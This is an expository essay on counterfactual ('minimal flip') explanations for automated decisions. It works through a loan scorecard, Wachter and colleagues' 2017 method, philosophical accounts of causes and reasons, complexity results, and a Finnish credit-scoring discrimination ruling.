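# Reasons and counterfactual explanations for AI decisions: the smallest change that flips an outcome, when it is reproducible, and what it proves

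## What counts as a reason and as a smallest change

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Engineers fit many of these systems to records of past cases, and the resulting model may contain millions of numbers that mean nothing to the applicant. A counterfactual explanation states that the system's output would have been different if the input had differed in a specified way. A lender can give one without describing how the system works internally, because it concerns only inputs and outputs. The idea entered the debate about automated decisions in 2017, and lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers have since disagreed about how much such an explanation tells anyone.

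Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan. It might tell her the reason was a missed payment on her record. Or it might tell her that the smallest change in her data that would have reversed the decision was an extra €10,000 in annual income. The literature usually calls such a change the closest or minimal counterfactual; a shorter name is "minimal flip." Both statements can be true of the same refusal, but they name different entries in her file, and someone who heard only one could not work out the other.

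### A scorecard

In this example, the lender uses a scorecard simple enough to work out by hand. An applicant gets 2 points for every €10,000 of annual income, loses 3 points for every missed payment and gains 1 point for every full year in their current job. The lender approves anyone with 10 points or more. The woman earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has held her job for three years. Her score is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8, so the lender refuses her.

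Three single changes would each have got her the loan:

| Change to her data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 | Loan |
| No missed payment | 8 − 0 + 3 = 11 | Loan |
| Two more years in the job | 8 − 3 + 5 = 10 | Loan |

A proposed change is valid if the decision reverses when someone runs the changed data through the system. All three of these changes are valid. A set of changes is irreducible if no smaller part of it would flip the decision alone. A raise of €10,000 together with one more year in the job would also get her the loan, but that pair is reducible because the raise is enough. An irreducible pair arises for a man with the same income and the same missed payment who has just started his job. He scores 5, and would score 8 without the missed payment, 7 with two years in the job, and 10 with both changes, so he needs both to get the loan.

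The scorecard has no rule for comparing euros with years and with missed payments, so it can't determine which of the woman's three changes is the smallest. People can reasonably choose different rules. The changes also differ in whether she can make them. She may get a raise, and she can wait two years, but she cannot go back and make the missed payment. Recourse usually means a change that the affected person can make to get a better outcome, so erasing the missed payment would flip the decision but would not count as recourse.

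### Causes, justifications and what people say afterwards

The word "reason" can mean what caused the refusal, what would justify it, or what the lender later says about it, and these can differ.

The causes of an event are everything that led to it. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, each with further causes behind it. One person calls the tyre the cause, another the drinking, and another the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis did not think these people disagreed about what had happened. They had picked out different parts of the same history because those parts struck them as remarkable, blameworthy or fixable. The loan was likewise refused because of the missed payment, but also because of an income of €40,000, a penalty of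 3 points that the lender could have set at 1, and a cut-off of 10 that it could have set at 8. A lender that mentions only the missed payment tells the truth but draws attention away from its own choices.

A justification requires a normative reason, which Metz (2018), in a philosophy thesis, treats as a relation of favouring or disfavouring, in which a fact counts for or against doing something. The missed payment plausibly counts against lending to the woman, since it bears on whether she will repay. Many causes of decisions are not reasons in this sense. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, the work that launched this kind of explanation, mention someone who believes that a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. A lender that awarded 2 points for being a Capricorn could truthfully tell the woman that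 a birthday in early January would have got her the loan. That statement would be valid but would not justify the decision, though it would still be useful because it would reveal the bad ground.

People also state reasons after a decision has been made. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), described judges' written opinions this way. An opinion sets out the rules and precedents that support the outcome, but these may not be what led the judge to it. Judges speak of judgments that "will not write", which suggests that they often sense the right outcome first and then look for legal support. Schauer called the view that judges mostly decide on non-legal grounds contested, but he thought it close to conventional wisdom that they make discretionary choices look as if earlier cases had compelled them.

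An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the output. Many judicial opinions would fail this standard, and explanations of software decisions can fail it too. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of European law. They noted that LIME and SHAP, two common tools that use sampling to estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, do not necessarily match the model they describe. A court's opinion, at least, is still useful when it is unfaithful, because other people can hold the court to what it wrote.

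### Why a reason reaches past its own case

Schauer explained how that works in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in a later book. He starts from everyday speech to show that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol counts in favor of a statin for every patient who has it, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it.

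Because reasons are general, giving one creates a commitment. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it helps to feed starving children in Africa. The friend then asks whether he will give to the friend's own charity, which does the same. Schauer can still decline, perhaps because the charities differ in some other respect or because he is out of money, but he now owes an answer that he did not owe before. He likens this to promising, because people reasonably rely on what one has said, and it is wrong to invite their reliance and then undercut it. The commitment is prima facie, meaning it holds unless something outweighs it.

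Courts sometimes fail to follow the reasons they give. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the United States Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce racial restrictions in private property deeds because private discrimination becomes the state's own act when the state enforces it. In later cases, the Court was unwilling to apply that reason to every will, contract and trespass claim, although it would cover them all. Schauer says this is typically what lawyers mean when they call a decision "unprincipled".

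The lender is in a similar position. If its reason for refusing the woman is a missed payment, a missed payment has to count against the next applicant too, even one the branch manager likes. A minimal flip commits the lender to less because it is about one person and one sum, which may be part of its appeal. Schauer observed that a court that wants to keep its freedom in future cases will give the narrowest reason it can, and a company has the same motive. But a flip that held only for this woman would be a strange explanation, because telling her that €50,000 would have been enough implies that income of that size matters in applications like hers.

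This is why near-duplicate inputs make a fair test. A near-duplicate differs from another input only in ways that should not matter, such as rounding, a trivial sum or a rewording. On Schauer's account, the ordinary way out of a commitment is to point to a relevant difference between the old case and the new one. A near-duplicate offers none. If the stated change would help one applicant and not her near-duplicate, the lender has no distinction to draw, and the woman can fairly conclude that the change was never much of a reason. (Outcomes are a separate matter. Any cut-off will separate some neighbours, and a lender that applies its cut-off of 10 to everyone breaks no commitment by doing so.)

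Grant Lamond argues in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent creates no rule, but settles the balance of reasons in the one case before the court, and that later courts must treat that case as correctly decided. If he is right, a stated reason binds less widely than Schauer supposed. The test by near-duplicates still works, because the balance of reasons cannot differ between cases that are alike in every relevant respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that individuals often just consider the merits of the question before them, while institutions treat an earlier decision as a constraint even when they doubt it. A lender that runs one scoring system over thousands of applications plainly belongs with the institutions.

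A harder objection to dismiss is that a reason can be applied consistently and still be bad. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, draws on the psychology of mental shortcuts to argue that judges see the facts of the case at hand as more typical of future cases than they are. A judge may therefore state a reason that fits later cases badly, and keeping to it would be consistent but unwise. Similarly, a lender that favors Capricorns could treat every near-duplicate alike and pass the consistency test. Passing would show that the lender stands by its reason, but showing that the reason is good would take a separate argument.

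### Why this and not that

When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) uses the story to show how an answer can be true and still miss the question. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks and not something else. Questions of the form "why this and not that?" are contrastive, and philosophers call the "that" the foil. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) likewise bases its formal theory of causal explanation on conversations in which people want to know what would have happened if things had been different.

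An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite something in the history of what happened that would not have been in the history of the alternative, or foil. Lewis illustrated this with his own trip to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the other cities, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

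In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that this rule was too permissive. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he preferred Monash. Lipton instead required an actual difference between the two cases, meaning a cause in one with no counterpart in the other. He admitted that this proposal was too simple, especially when several differences work together or against each other.

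On the scorecard, the reason the woman was refused a loan depends on whom she is compared with. Two colleagues who have also been in their jobs for three years both got loans. One earns the same €40,000 but has never missed a payment, so he scores 11 points. Compared with him, she was refused because of her missed payment. The other has also missed one payment but earns €50,000, which gives a score of 10. Compared with this colleague, she was refused because of her income. Both reasons can be right, because they answer different questions.

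Lipton added that comparing one person with another is a substitute for the experiment we would like to run, which would compare a person with himself in a world where the result was different. Nobody can run that experiment with people and diseases, but anyone with access to a scoring system can change one entry in the woman's file, leave the rest alone and run the file again. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about what might have been, and they can check it this way in a second.

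The check shows how the system responds to a changed file, but in real life a change to one entry may also change others. If the woman got her €10,000 by moving to a new employer, her three years in the job would fall to zero, and she would score 10 − 3 + 0 = 7, one point worse than before.

The word "closest" in "closest counterfactual" comes from Lewis. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* he held, roughly, that "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. The search for a minimal flip instead starts from the result the applicant wanted, looks for the nearest world in which she gets it, and notes how her data differ there. Lipton noted that reasoning backwards like this, from a different result to what must have come before it, is peculiarly vague. If the match had not lit, for example, it is unclear whether anyone would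 have struck it. The woman's three flips show the same problem on a small scale. Once someone picks one of them, however, the counterfactual goes from data to result and is definite enough to test.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their approach differs from Lewis's. They change some variables and hold the others fixed, which they thought closer to the "mini-surgeries" that the computer scientist Judea Pearl performs on systems of equations than to Lewis's "miracles", the small breaches of natural law that start an alternative course of events. They also left open how to measure closeness, on which philosophers have never reached a consensus.

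White and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a counterfactual alone is an incomplete explanation. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explaining an outcome means showing which factors it depends on and how. That takes an equation as well as examples. The woman who hears about the €10,000 does not learn that a missed payment subtracts 3 points, or that two years in the job add as many points as the raise.

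A bare counterfactual can also hide a factor that counted. White and colleagues borrow a stock example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two vandals throw rocks at a window at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. A test that removes one cause at a time would count neither rock as a cause, because the window would still break without it. The same problem arises for the man who had just started his job. Without his missed payment, he would still have only 8 points, so the lender could truthfully say that the missed payment made no difference to the result, although it lowered his score by 3 points. Philosophers have long struggled with cases in which such tests give the wrong answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that two decades of debate cast doubt on any simple counterfactual analysis of causation.

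The complaint seems right but limited. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give several different changes that would flip the decision, rather than a single ideal one. Those would give the woman a rough idea of the trade-offs, though still not the equation.

### Four ways to repeat an explanation

If a stated reason carries a commitment, asking for the explanation again should produce the same one. "Again" can mean more than one thing, and a lender could meet this standard in one sense but not in another.

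The simplest way to check whether an explanation is reproducible is to run the same input again. Fresz and colleagues use the term "consistency" for the property that identical inputs should yield identical explanations. The woman's score comes out at 8 every time, but her explanation might change. A program that searches in random order for changes that flip the decision could report income today and years in the job tomorrow, even if nothing about her or the lender's rules has changed. Explanation methods that rely on sampling can vary in this way.

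Schauer's argument supports repeating the test on a near-duplicate input. The matching property in Fresz and colleagues' list is continuity, which requires that a small change in the input bring only a small change in the explanation. For a minimal flip, the two checks are whether the same change also flips the near-duplicate and whether a new search on the near-duplicate returns the same factors. An explanation that passes both checks is reproducible.

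The case is harder when the model is retrained, as lenders do when new data come in. Suppose retraining raises the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 4. The woman now scores 7, and the €10,000 raise takes her only to 9. She has done what the explanation described but still has no loan. Wachter and colleagues limit their aim to telling the applicant what would change the result "based on the current decision-making model". Whether the lender should honour the old statement anyway is a question about promises that computation can't settle.

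Finally, an outsider, such as the applicant's lawyer, a regulator or a journalist, can recompute the explanation. They can do this by hand for the scorecard. For a private model, they need a way to query it and a record of the exact input and the version used for the decision. Fresz and colleagues note that the law may require a lender to keep explanations in a form that others can examine later. They also report the view of Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada that explaining a system is different from disclosing it, and that only disclosure allows proper scrutiny.

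### Answering for a decision

Accountability means having to answer for a decision to someone who can judge the answer and impose a sanction. The lender, not the scoring model, is accountable in this sense, for instance to a court or a supervisory authority, and it can offer them an explanation as part of its answer. Knowing the smallest change that would flip the decision can help the woman plan, but she cannot sanction the lender and usually cannot check what it told her.

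Lawyers hope that having to give reasons will improve decisions as well as record them. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) describe the expectation that writing reasons down should make judges deliberate more, and that the added accountability should keep them closer to the law. They found no earlier study of whether giving reasons makes judges less inclined to depart from formal rules. A scoring program can't gain the first benefit, because it computes the score before it produces the explanation, and nobody deliberates while the explanation is written. Any discipline the explanation brings has to come from the people who run the system and their knowledge that someone else may recompute it.

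## The 2017 proposal to explain decisions by the nearest different outcome

In 2017 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers were arguing over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gave no binding right, and that even a binding one would be difficult to implement because complex models are hard to explain to anyone and companies want to protect their trade secrets. They proposed telling people what would have changed the decision instead of explaining the model. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns only that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000.

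### Three aims and a closed box

Wachter and colleagues proposed that an explanation should help the person who receives it understand why the system reached its decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what she could change to get a better result next time. They wanted companies to give counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, whether or not a human had taken part. That went well beyond what they thought the GDPR required, although the EU's Court of Justice later said something similar in a case about an Austrian credit-scoring firm.

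One counterfactual rarely serves all three aims. Suppose the woman from the scorecard example never missed a payment and her file is wrong. If the lender tells her she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she knows what to dispute. If it tells her instead that she would have got it with €10,000 more income, she has a target but no hint of the error.

The claim that nobody has to look inside the model is less true for whoever computes the explanation than for the applicant. The search that Wachter and colleagues used follows the model's slopes (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly), which the lender can get from its own model. An outsider who can only submit files and see the results can still check in one run whether a given change flips the outcome, but would need a slower method to find such a change.

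*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) credits the idea to a 2014 article by David Martens and Provost. Martens and Provost looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as "adult". Wachter and colleagues knew the work and thought their shortcut for finding such words would not extend easily to quantities such as income, or even to adding words. Wachter and colleagues' own formula covers any input with numbers in it.

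### The formula

Engineers fit a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match known answers. Wachter and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead. Write x for the applicant's data, x′ for a changed version of it, f(x′) for the system's score on the changed version, and y′ for the score she wants. The search looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

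λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared difference between the target and the score for the changed data, x′. The second is the distance between x′ and the real data. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the first term. When λ is small, the solution barely changes the data and misses the target, so the program solves the problem, raises λ, and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

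The scorecard can illustrate the method with one adjustment. It awards 2 points for each complete €10,000 of income, so the score is flat between thresholds and gives a search that follows slopes no direction to move in. This calculation therefore assumes that points rise in proportion to income, euro by euro. The woman has 8 points and needs 10, only her income may change, and a raise of €15,000 counts as one unit of distance.

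| λ | Raise that minimises the sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €1,667 | 8.33 |
| 1 | €9,167 | 9.83 |
| 10 | €9,917 | 9.98 |

The raise approaches €10,000 as λ grows, but no finite λ reaches it, so all three of these raises would leave her without a loan. Wachter and colleagues avoid this in their mathematics by letting λ grow without limit, but a program has to stop at a finite value. A lender that uses the method should therefore run the changed file through the system before telling anyone that the change is valid.

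The search can also get stuck at a local minimum, a change that is better than any similar change but worse than one further away. To address this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search several times from random starting values and kept the best result. They suggested using the other local minima as additional explanations. The reported change is therefore the closest one the search found, which may not be the closest one that exists.

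### How far apart are two applicants?

The distance d needs a rule for comparing euros, years and missed payments, which the scorecard lacked. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread among the people in the data, and adding up the results. They measured spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of people's distances from the median value. If five applicants earn €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €55,000 and €100,000, the median is €40,000, the distances from it are €20,000, €10,000, zero, €15,000 and €60,000, and the median distance is €15,000. If the richest applicant earned a million euros instead, the median absolute deviation would still be €15,000, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would rise sharply.

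The distance was also chosen because people find an explanation easier to understand when it involves fewer changes. Minimising a sum of absolute differences tends to change only a few features, whereas minimising a sum of squared differences tends to spread small changes over all of them.

With a spread of €15,000 for income, one missed payment for missed payments and 4 years for time in the job, the woman's three flips now have an order:

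| Change to her data | Distance if years have a spread of 4 | Distance if years have a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Two more years in the job | 0.5 | 1 |

With the first set of spreads, the smallest change is two more years in the job. If the lender had measured the spreads among applicants under thirty, whose time in a job varies less, and got 2 years instead of 4, the smallest change would be the raise, even though the woman and the rule that refused her are the same. Her explanation therefore depends on which applicants the lender used to measure the spreads.

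The formula also fails when the median gap is zero, because it divides by that gap. This happens with missed payments if more than half of the applicants have never missed one, which is likely at most lenders. The lender then has to choose its own number to divide by.

### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on data about American law students that researchers often use to study bias. They trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Even this small network had 941 weights by their count, too many to explain to a student one by one. They then asked what would have to change about each of five students for the network to predict an average grade.

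The counterfactual depended heavily on the distance measure. One white student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a predicted grade below average.

| Distance | Grade-point average needed | LSAT score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Plain differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

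American grade-point averages normally stop at about 4, so the first row makes no sense. This result comes from treating one grade point as equal to one LSAT point, although grades vary much less. Another student, whose predicted grade was above average, would have needed a grade-point average of −1.6 to bring the prediction down. Wachter and colleagues preferred the version in the last row, which gives the student one number to think about.

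The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search treated it as a quantity and returned values such as 0.3 and −1. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and kept the closer result. With their preferred distance measure, the flips for the three white students changed only the LSAT score, while those for the two Black students also changed race. One of the Black students, who had an LSAT score of 28, would have had an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

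A flip that includes race is evidence of bias. Altering a feature that makes no difference would only make the change larger, so if the smallest change includes race, it shows that the prediction depended on race. As Wachter and colleagues pointed out, an explanation that leaves race out doesn't show that the prediction was independent of it. The same network scored the white students, and race affected their predictions too, but none of their three explanations mentioned it.

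The flip doesn't help the Black student as recourse. A second search with race held fixed would give an LSAT score to aim for, presumably above 33.5, and the gap between the two scores would be a rough measure of the bias in LSAT points. Two of the white students already had above-average predictions, so their flips show changes that would lower them. One student's LSAT score would have had to drop from 39 to 34. Nobody would act on that, though it might help the student understand the prediction.

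For a harder example, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to estimate the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage, using eight variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They looked for changes that would bring each woman's risk score to 0.5, and kept every variable within its range in the data. One woman would have scored 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3, and another with a level of 169.5. A third needed both a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

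All three scores were 0.51 rather than 0.5 because the search stops when it is close enough. If a clinic treated everyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk, a woman whose score fell to 0.51 would still be classed as high-risk.

A doctor might object that the search changes insulin and glucose separately even though they affect each other. Wachter and colleagues accepted this. They thought it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public, and they argued that one important use of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their data. A clerk can mistype one entry and leave the rest correct, so changing entries one at a time is reasonable for that purpose. This argument is weaker when the woman wants to know what to do about her health. The examples show that the search runs and gives short answers, but Wachter and colleagues did not test whether the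 counterfactuals helped patients or students understand their predictions.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

Later researchers have used "minimal" in at least four ways, which can give different answers for the same person. We can compare them using the man who had just started his job. He earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has 5 points, so he needs 5 more. The scorecard is unchanged, with points only for complete steps of €10,000, and the spread for time in the job is 2 years.

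| What "smallest" means | What would have got him the loan |
|---|---|
| Least distance | No missed payment and €10,000 more income (distance 1.67) |
| Fewest features | Five years in the job (distance 2.5), or €30,000 more income (distance 2) |
| Irreducible set | Any of the above, or no missed payment and two years in the job |
| Fewest features set to a reference value | Any two of his three entries, replaced with those of a typical successful applicant |

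The first row is the 2017 definition. The second counts how many entries change and ignores by how much, so it can recommend a raise of €30,000. The third, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues use, is the weakest requirement, since a change with the least distance is always irreducible. If it had an unnecessary part, dropping that part would shorten the distance. An irreducible explanation has no unnecessary changes, but many different sets of changes can be irreducible. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, calls explanations with the fewest changes c-explanations and irreducible ones s-explanations.

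*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) introduced the fourth meaning, the sparse explanation value. This is the smallest number of a person's entries that must be replaced with those of a reference case to flip the decision. The reference case is usually an average member of the group with the other outcome. Suppose the typical successful applicant earns €60,000, has no missed payments and has four years in the job, for 16 points. The man would score 9 with the typical income, 8 with the typical payment record and 9 with the typical time in the job. No single replacement is enough, but any two are, so his sparse explanation value is 2. A second version starts from the reference case and counts the fewest of the man's entries needed to flip its decision, which is also 2 here.

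The value depends on the choice of reference. If the typical successful applicant had five years in the job instead of four, that one replacement would bring the man to 10 points and lower his value to 1. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) describe a 21-year-old who is told that a credit history of 15 years instead of 3 would have got the loan. This single change flips the decision, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six. They found that a distant reference tends to give explanations with fewer but larger changes. Their remedies include using one reference for each cluster of similar people and choosing the nearest.

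They also criticise ordinary closest counterfactuals for making small changes to many variables. This seems fair for squared distances, but less so for the distance Wachter and colleagues recommended, which changed one or two entries for each law student. They also cite experiments in which people found the closest counterfactuals unnatural, an objection that is harder to answer. They suggest this is because these cases lie right beside the decision boundary, where nobody has much sense of why a case should fall on one side or the other.

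### What it costs to be sure

Checking that a change flips the outcome takes one run of the model, but proving that no smaller change would also flip it can take far longer. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs, and each additional feature doubles that number. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out which kinds of model allow a faster method than trying every input. They considered only yes-or-no features and measured a change by how many features it alters.

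The fewest changes that flip a decision are easy to find for linear models, which, like the scorecard, add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. A program ranks the features by how far flipping each would move the total towards the other outcome, then flips them in that order until the decision changes. For decision trees, which reach an outcome through a series of branching questions, a program starts from the ends of the branches and works back, noting at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the other outcome. Both methods take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

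Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change that flips a neural network's outcome is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof shows that a fast method for networks would also solve a well-known hard problem: given a diagram of points joined by lines, pick the fewest points that touch every line. For a restricted class of networks, and under a further unproven assumption, they also showed that the problem gets harder with depth, so it is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

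The choice of distance can matter here as much as the choice of model. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decide a new case by majority vote among the k most similar past cases. If straight-line distance measures both similarity and the size of a change, a program can find the closest flip in polynomial time for any fixed k. The problem becomes NP-complete if both are measured by summing absolute differences, the kind of distance Wachter and colleagues favoured.

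Results like these concern the worst case, and real cases are often easier. In the same 2026 study, with k set to 1, general-purpose solvers found explanations in under two minutes on data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of past cases. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 made the system classify it as a 9. A loan application has far fewer entries than that image, so a lender with a modest model probably can't claim that the computation is impossible, though the claim is more credible for a large neural network.

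Flips still take little computation compared with sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that guarantee the outcome whatever the other features are. In an example from the 2020 paper, a journal tells an author that it rejected a manuscript because it ran to more than 10 pages in a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. One changed case is enough to confirm a flip, but confirming this sufficient reason requires showing that every possible manuscript with those two features would be rejected. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that for neural networks even approximating its size well is intractable in general.

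A lender that runs the 2017 search on a neural network can promise that the change it reports would flip the decision, but it usually can't promise that this is the smallest such change. An applicant's lawyer could refute a claim that it is the smallest by finding one smaller change that also flips the decision, while confirming the claim would take a computationally intensive search.

### The same search as an attack

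Image recognition researchers had been running nearly the same search for years, but to fool models rather than explain them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Changes to a photograph that a person would barely notice can make a classifier give it an entirely different label. DeepFool, a well-known method, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name" and noted that many techniques developed for such attacks would also make explanations fast to compute.

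Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between these attacks and counterfactual explanations. The attacks mostly used distances that favour tiny changes to very many pixels, which nobody could read as an explanation. The altered images also seemed to lie slightly outside the range of real ones. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as a close one. They thought more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals to explain decisions about images.

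Loan files are simpler than photographs, but a credit model with several hundred inputs might still reverse its decision if thirty of them each changed by a trivial amount. That counterfactual would be valid and very close to the original file, but worthless as a reason for refusing the applicant. An engineer could learn from it that the model is fragile around this applicant's data. The usual remedy is to accept only plausible counterfactuals, which resemble real cases. Some researchers hope this will also make explanations more stable.

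Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that changing an input and observing the output shows what caused the system's decision, but not necessarily what causes anything in the outside world. For example, a loan applicant may learn that a higher income figure would raise her score, but this doesn't show whether earning more makes people more likely to repay. Even a plausible flip therefore has something in common with an attack, since an applicant could inflate the figure to raise her score without becoming more likely to repay.

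### Which distance, and which flip

Wachter and colleagues called their distance a sensible first choice that users should adapt to the subject and the task. They listed considerations that might guide the choice, including what the person can do, which variables can change, how sensitive the information is, and what the law requires lenders to disclose. They did not say how to turn these considerations into numbers.

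Part of the difficulty is that their three aims call for different distances. Someone contesting a decision should look first at the entries most likely to be wrong, while someone trying to do better next time should look at the changes that take the least effort. The spread of a feature among other applicants measures neither. Even if incomes have a spread of €15,000, a nurse on a fixed pay scale may find a raise of €10,000 much harder to get than the formula implies. Wachter and colleagues defended their distance statistically as a model of errors in data, which suits contesting a decision better than doing better next time.

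Even if everyone agreed on how to measure distance, several flips could tie for the smallest. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 5 of 10 conditions, and each condition counts equally toward the distance, an applicant who meets none has 252 smallest flips, one for each set of five conditions she could meet. Bertossi wrote logic programs that can list every smallest flip and exclude impossible ones, such as becoming younger. But a refusal letter listing 252 alternatives would not be useful, so someone has to choose among them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes such explanations as highlighting some features while withholding others, a choice that rests partly on unstated assumptions about what people can change.

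The lender makes that choice, and it has its own interests. For example, it might prefer not to mention the missed payment because its payment system has been recording payments late. On the original spreads, the woman's smallest change is two more years in the job. If the lender sets the spread for time in the job at 2 years, the smallest change is the raise. If it also sets the spread for missed payments at 3, the smallest change is the missed payment. The lender can therefore make any of her three flips the smallest by adjusting two numbers, and each explanation would pass a check for validity. An outsider could detect this only if the lender had put its distance on record before it refused her.

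## A Finnish loan refusal that turned on sex and language

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials on credit from a Finnish online shop. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him and, unlike the lender in the scorecard example, did not tell him what change would have reversed the decision. When he asked why he had been refused, it answered that its decision needed no justification. It later said it had used a rating from a credit-scoring service, and conceded that such ratings might seem unfair because they ignore the individual's own creditworthiness. This account comes from *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group.

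The man complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. He had no payment defaults on record, so his score came from his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The system gave fewer points for belonging to groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody asked about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

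Any one of those changes would have reversed the refusal, but the man had come away from the company with a different explanation. Svea's country manager told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that the customer had wrongly understood that his place of residence decided the matter. The manager said the company had expressed itself badly and that residence was only one component of the score.

In decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine that Svea would have to pay only if it failed to change its methods within six months. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports in *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the company had treated him worse on several protected grounds at once. Svea said it would appeal but never did.

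A second complaint against the same company, easily confused with this one, went to a different official, the Data Protection Ombudsman. The European Data Protection Board publicised his order in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). Svea had applied a fixed upper age limit, and the Ombudsman held that age alone does not indicate a person's solvency or willingness to pay. He ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the complainant and to make its notices to other applicants clearer. GDPR Register, a software vendor, summarised a newspaper story about the case in *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint*. According to that summary, the complainant was a man of 83 who had also bought building supplies, and Svea had refused him an explanation, saying its decision process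 was a trade secret.

### What the flip added to the case

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote the tribunal's reasoning at length. The tribunal accepted that a lender may check creditworthiness. It held, however, that this means looking at a person's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide solely on statistics about other people. It then took the four attributes in turn:

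| Attribute | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Sex | Never acceptable as a factor in the decision |
| Mother tongue | Unacceptable, because scoring by it separates people along ethnic lines |
| Place of residence | Unacceptable, because Svea had no evidence that an area's record says anything about one resident's ability to repay |
| Age | Possibly acceptable for young people with little credit history, but not as Svea used it |

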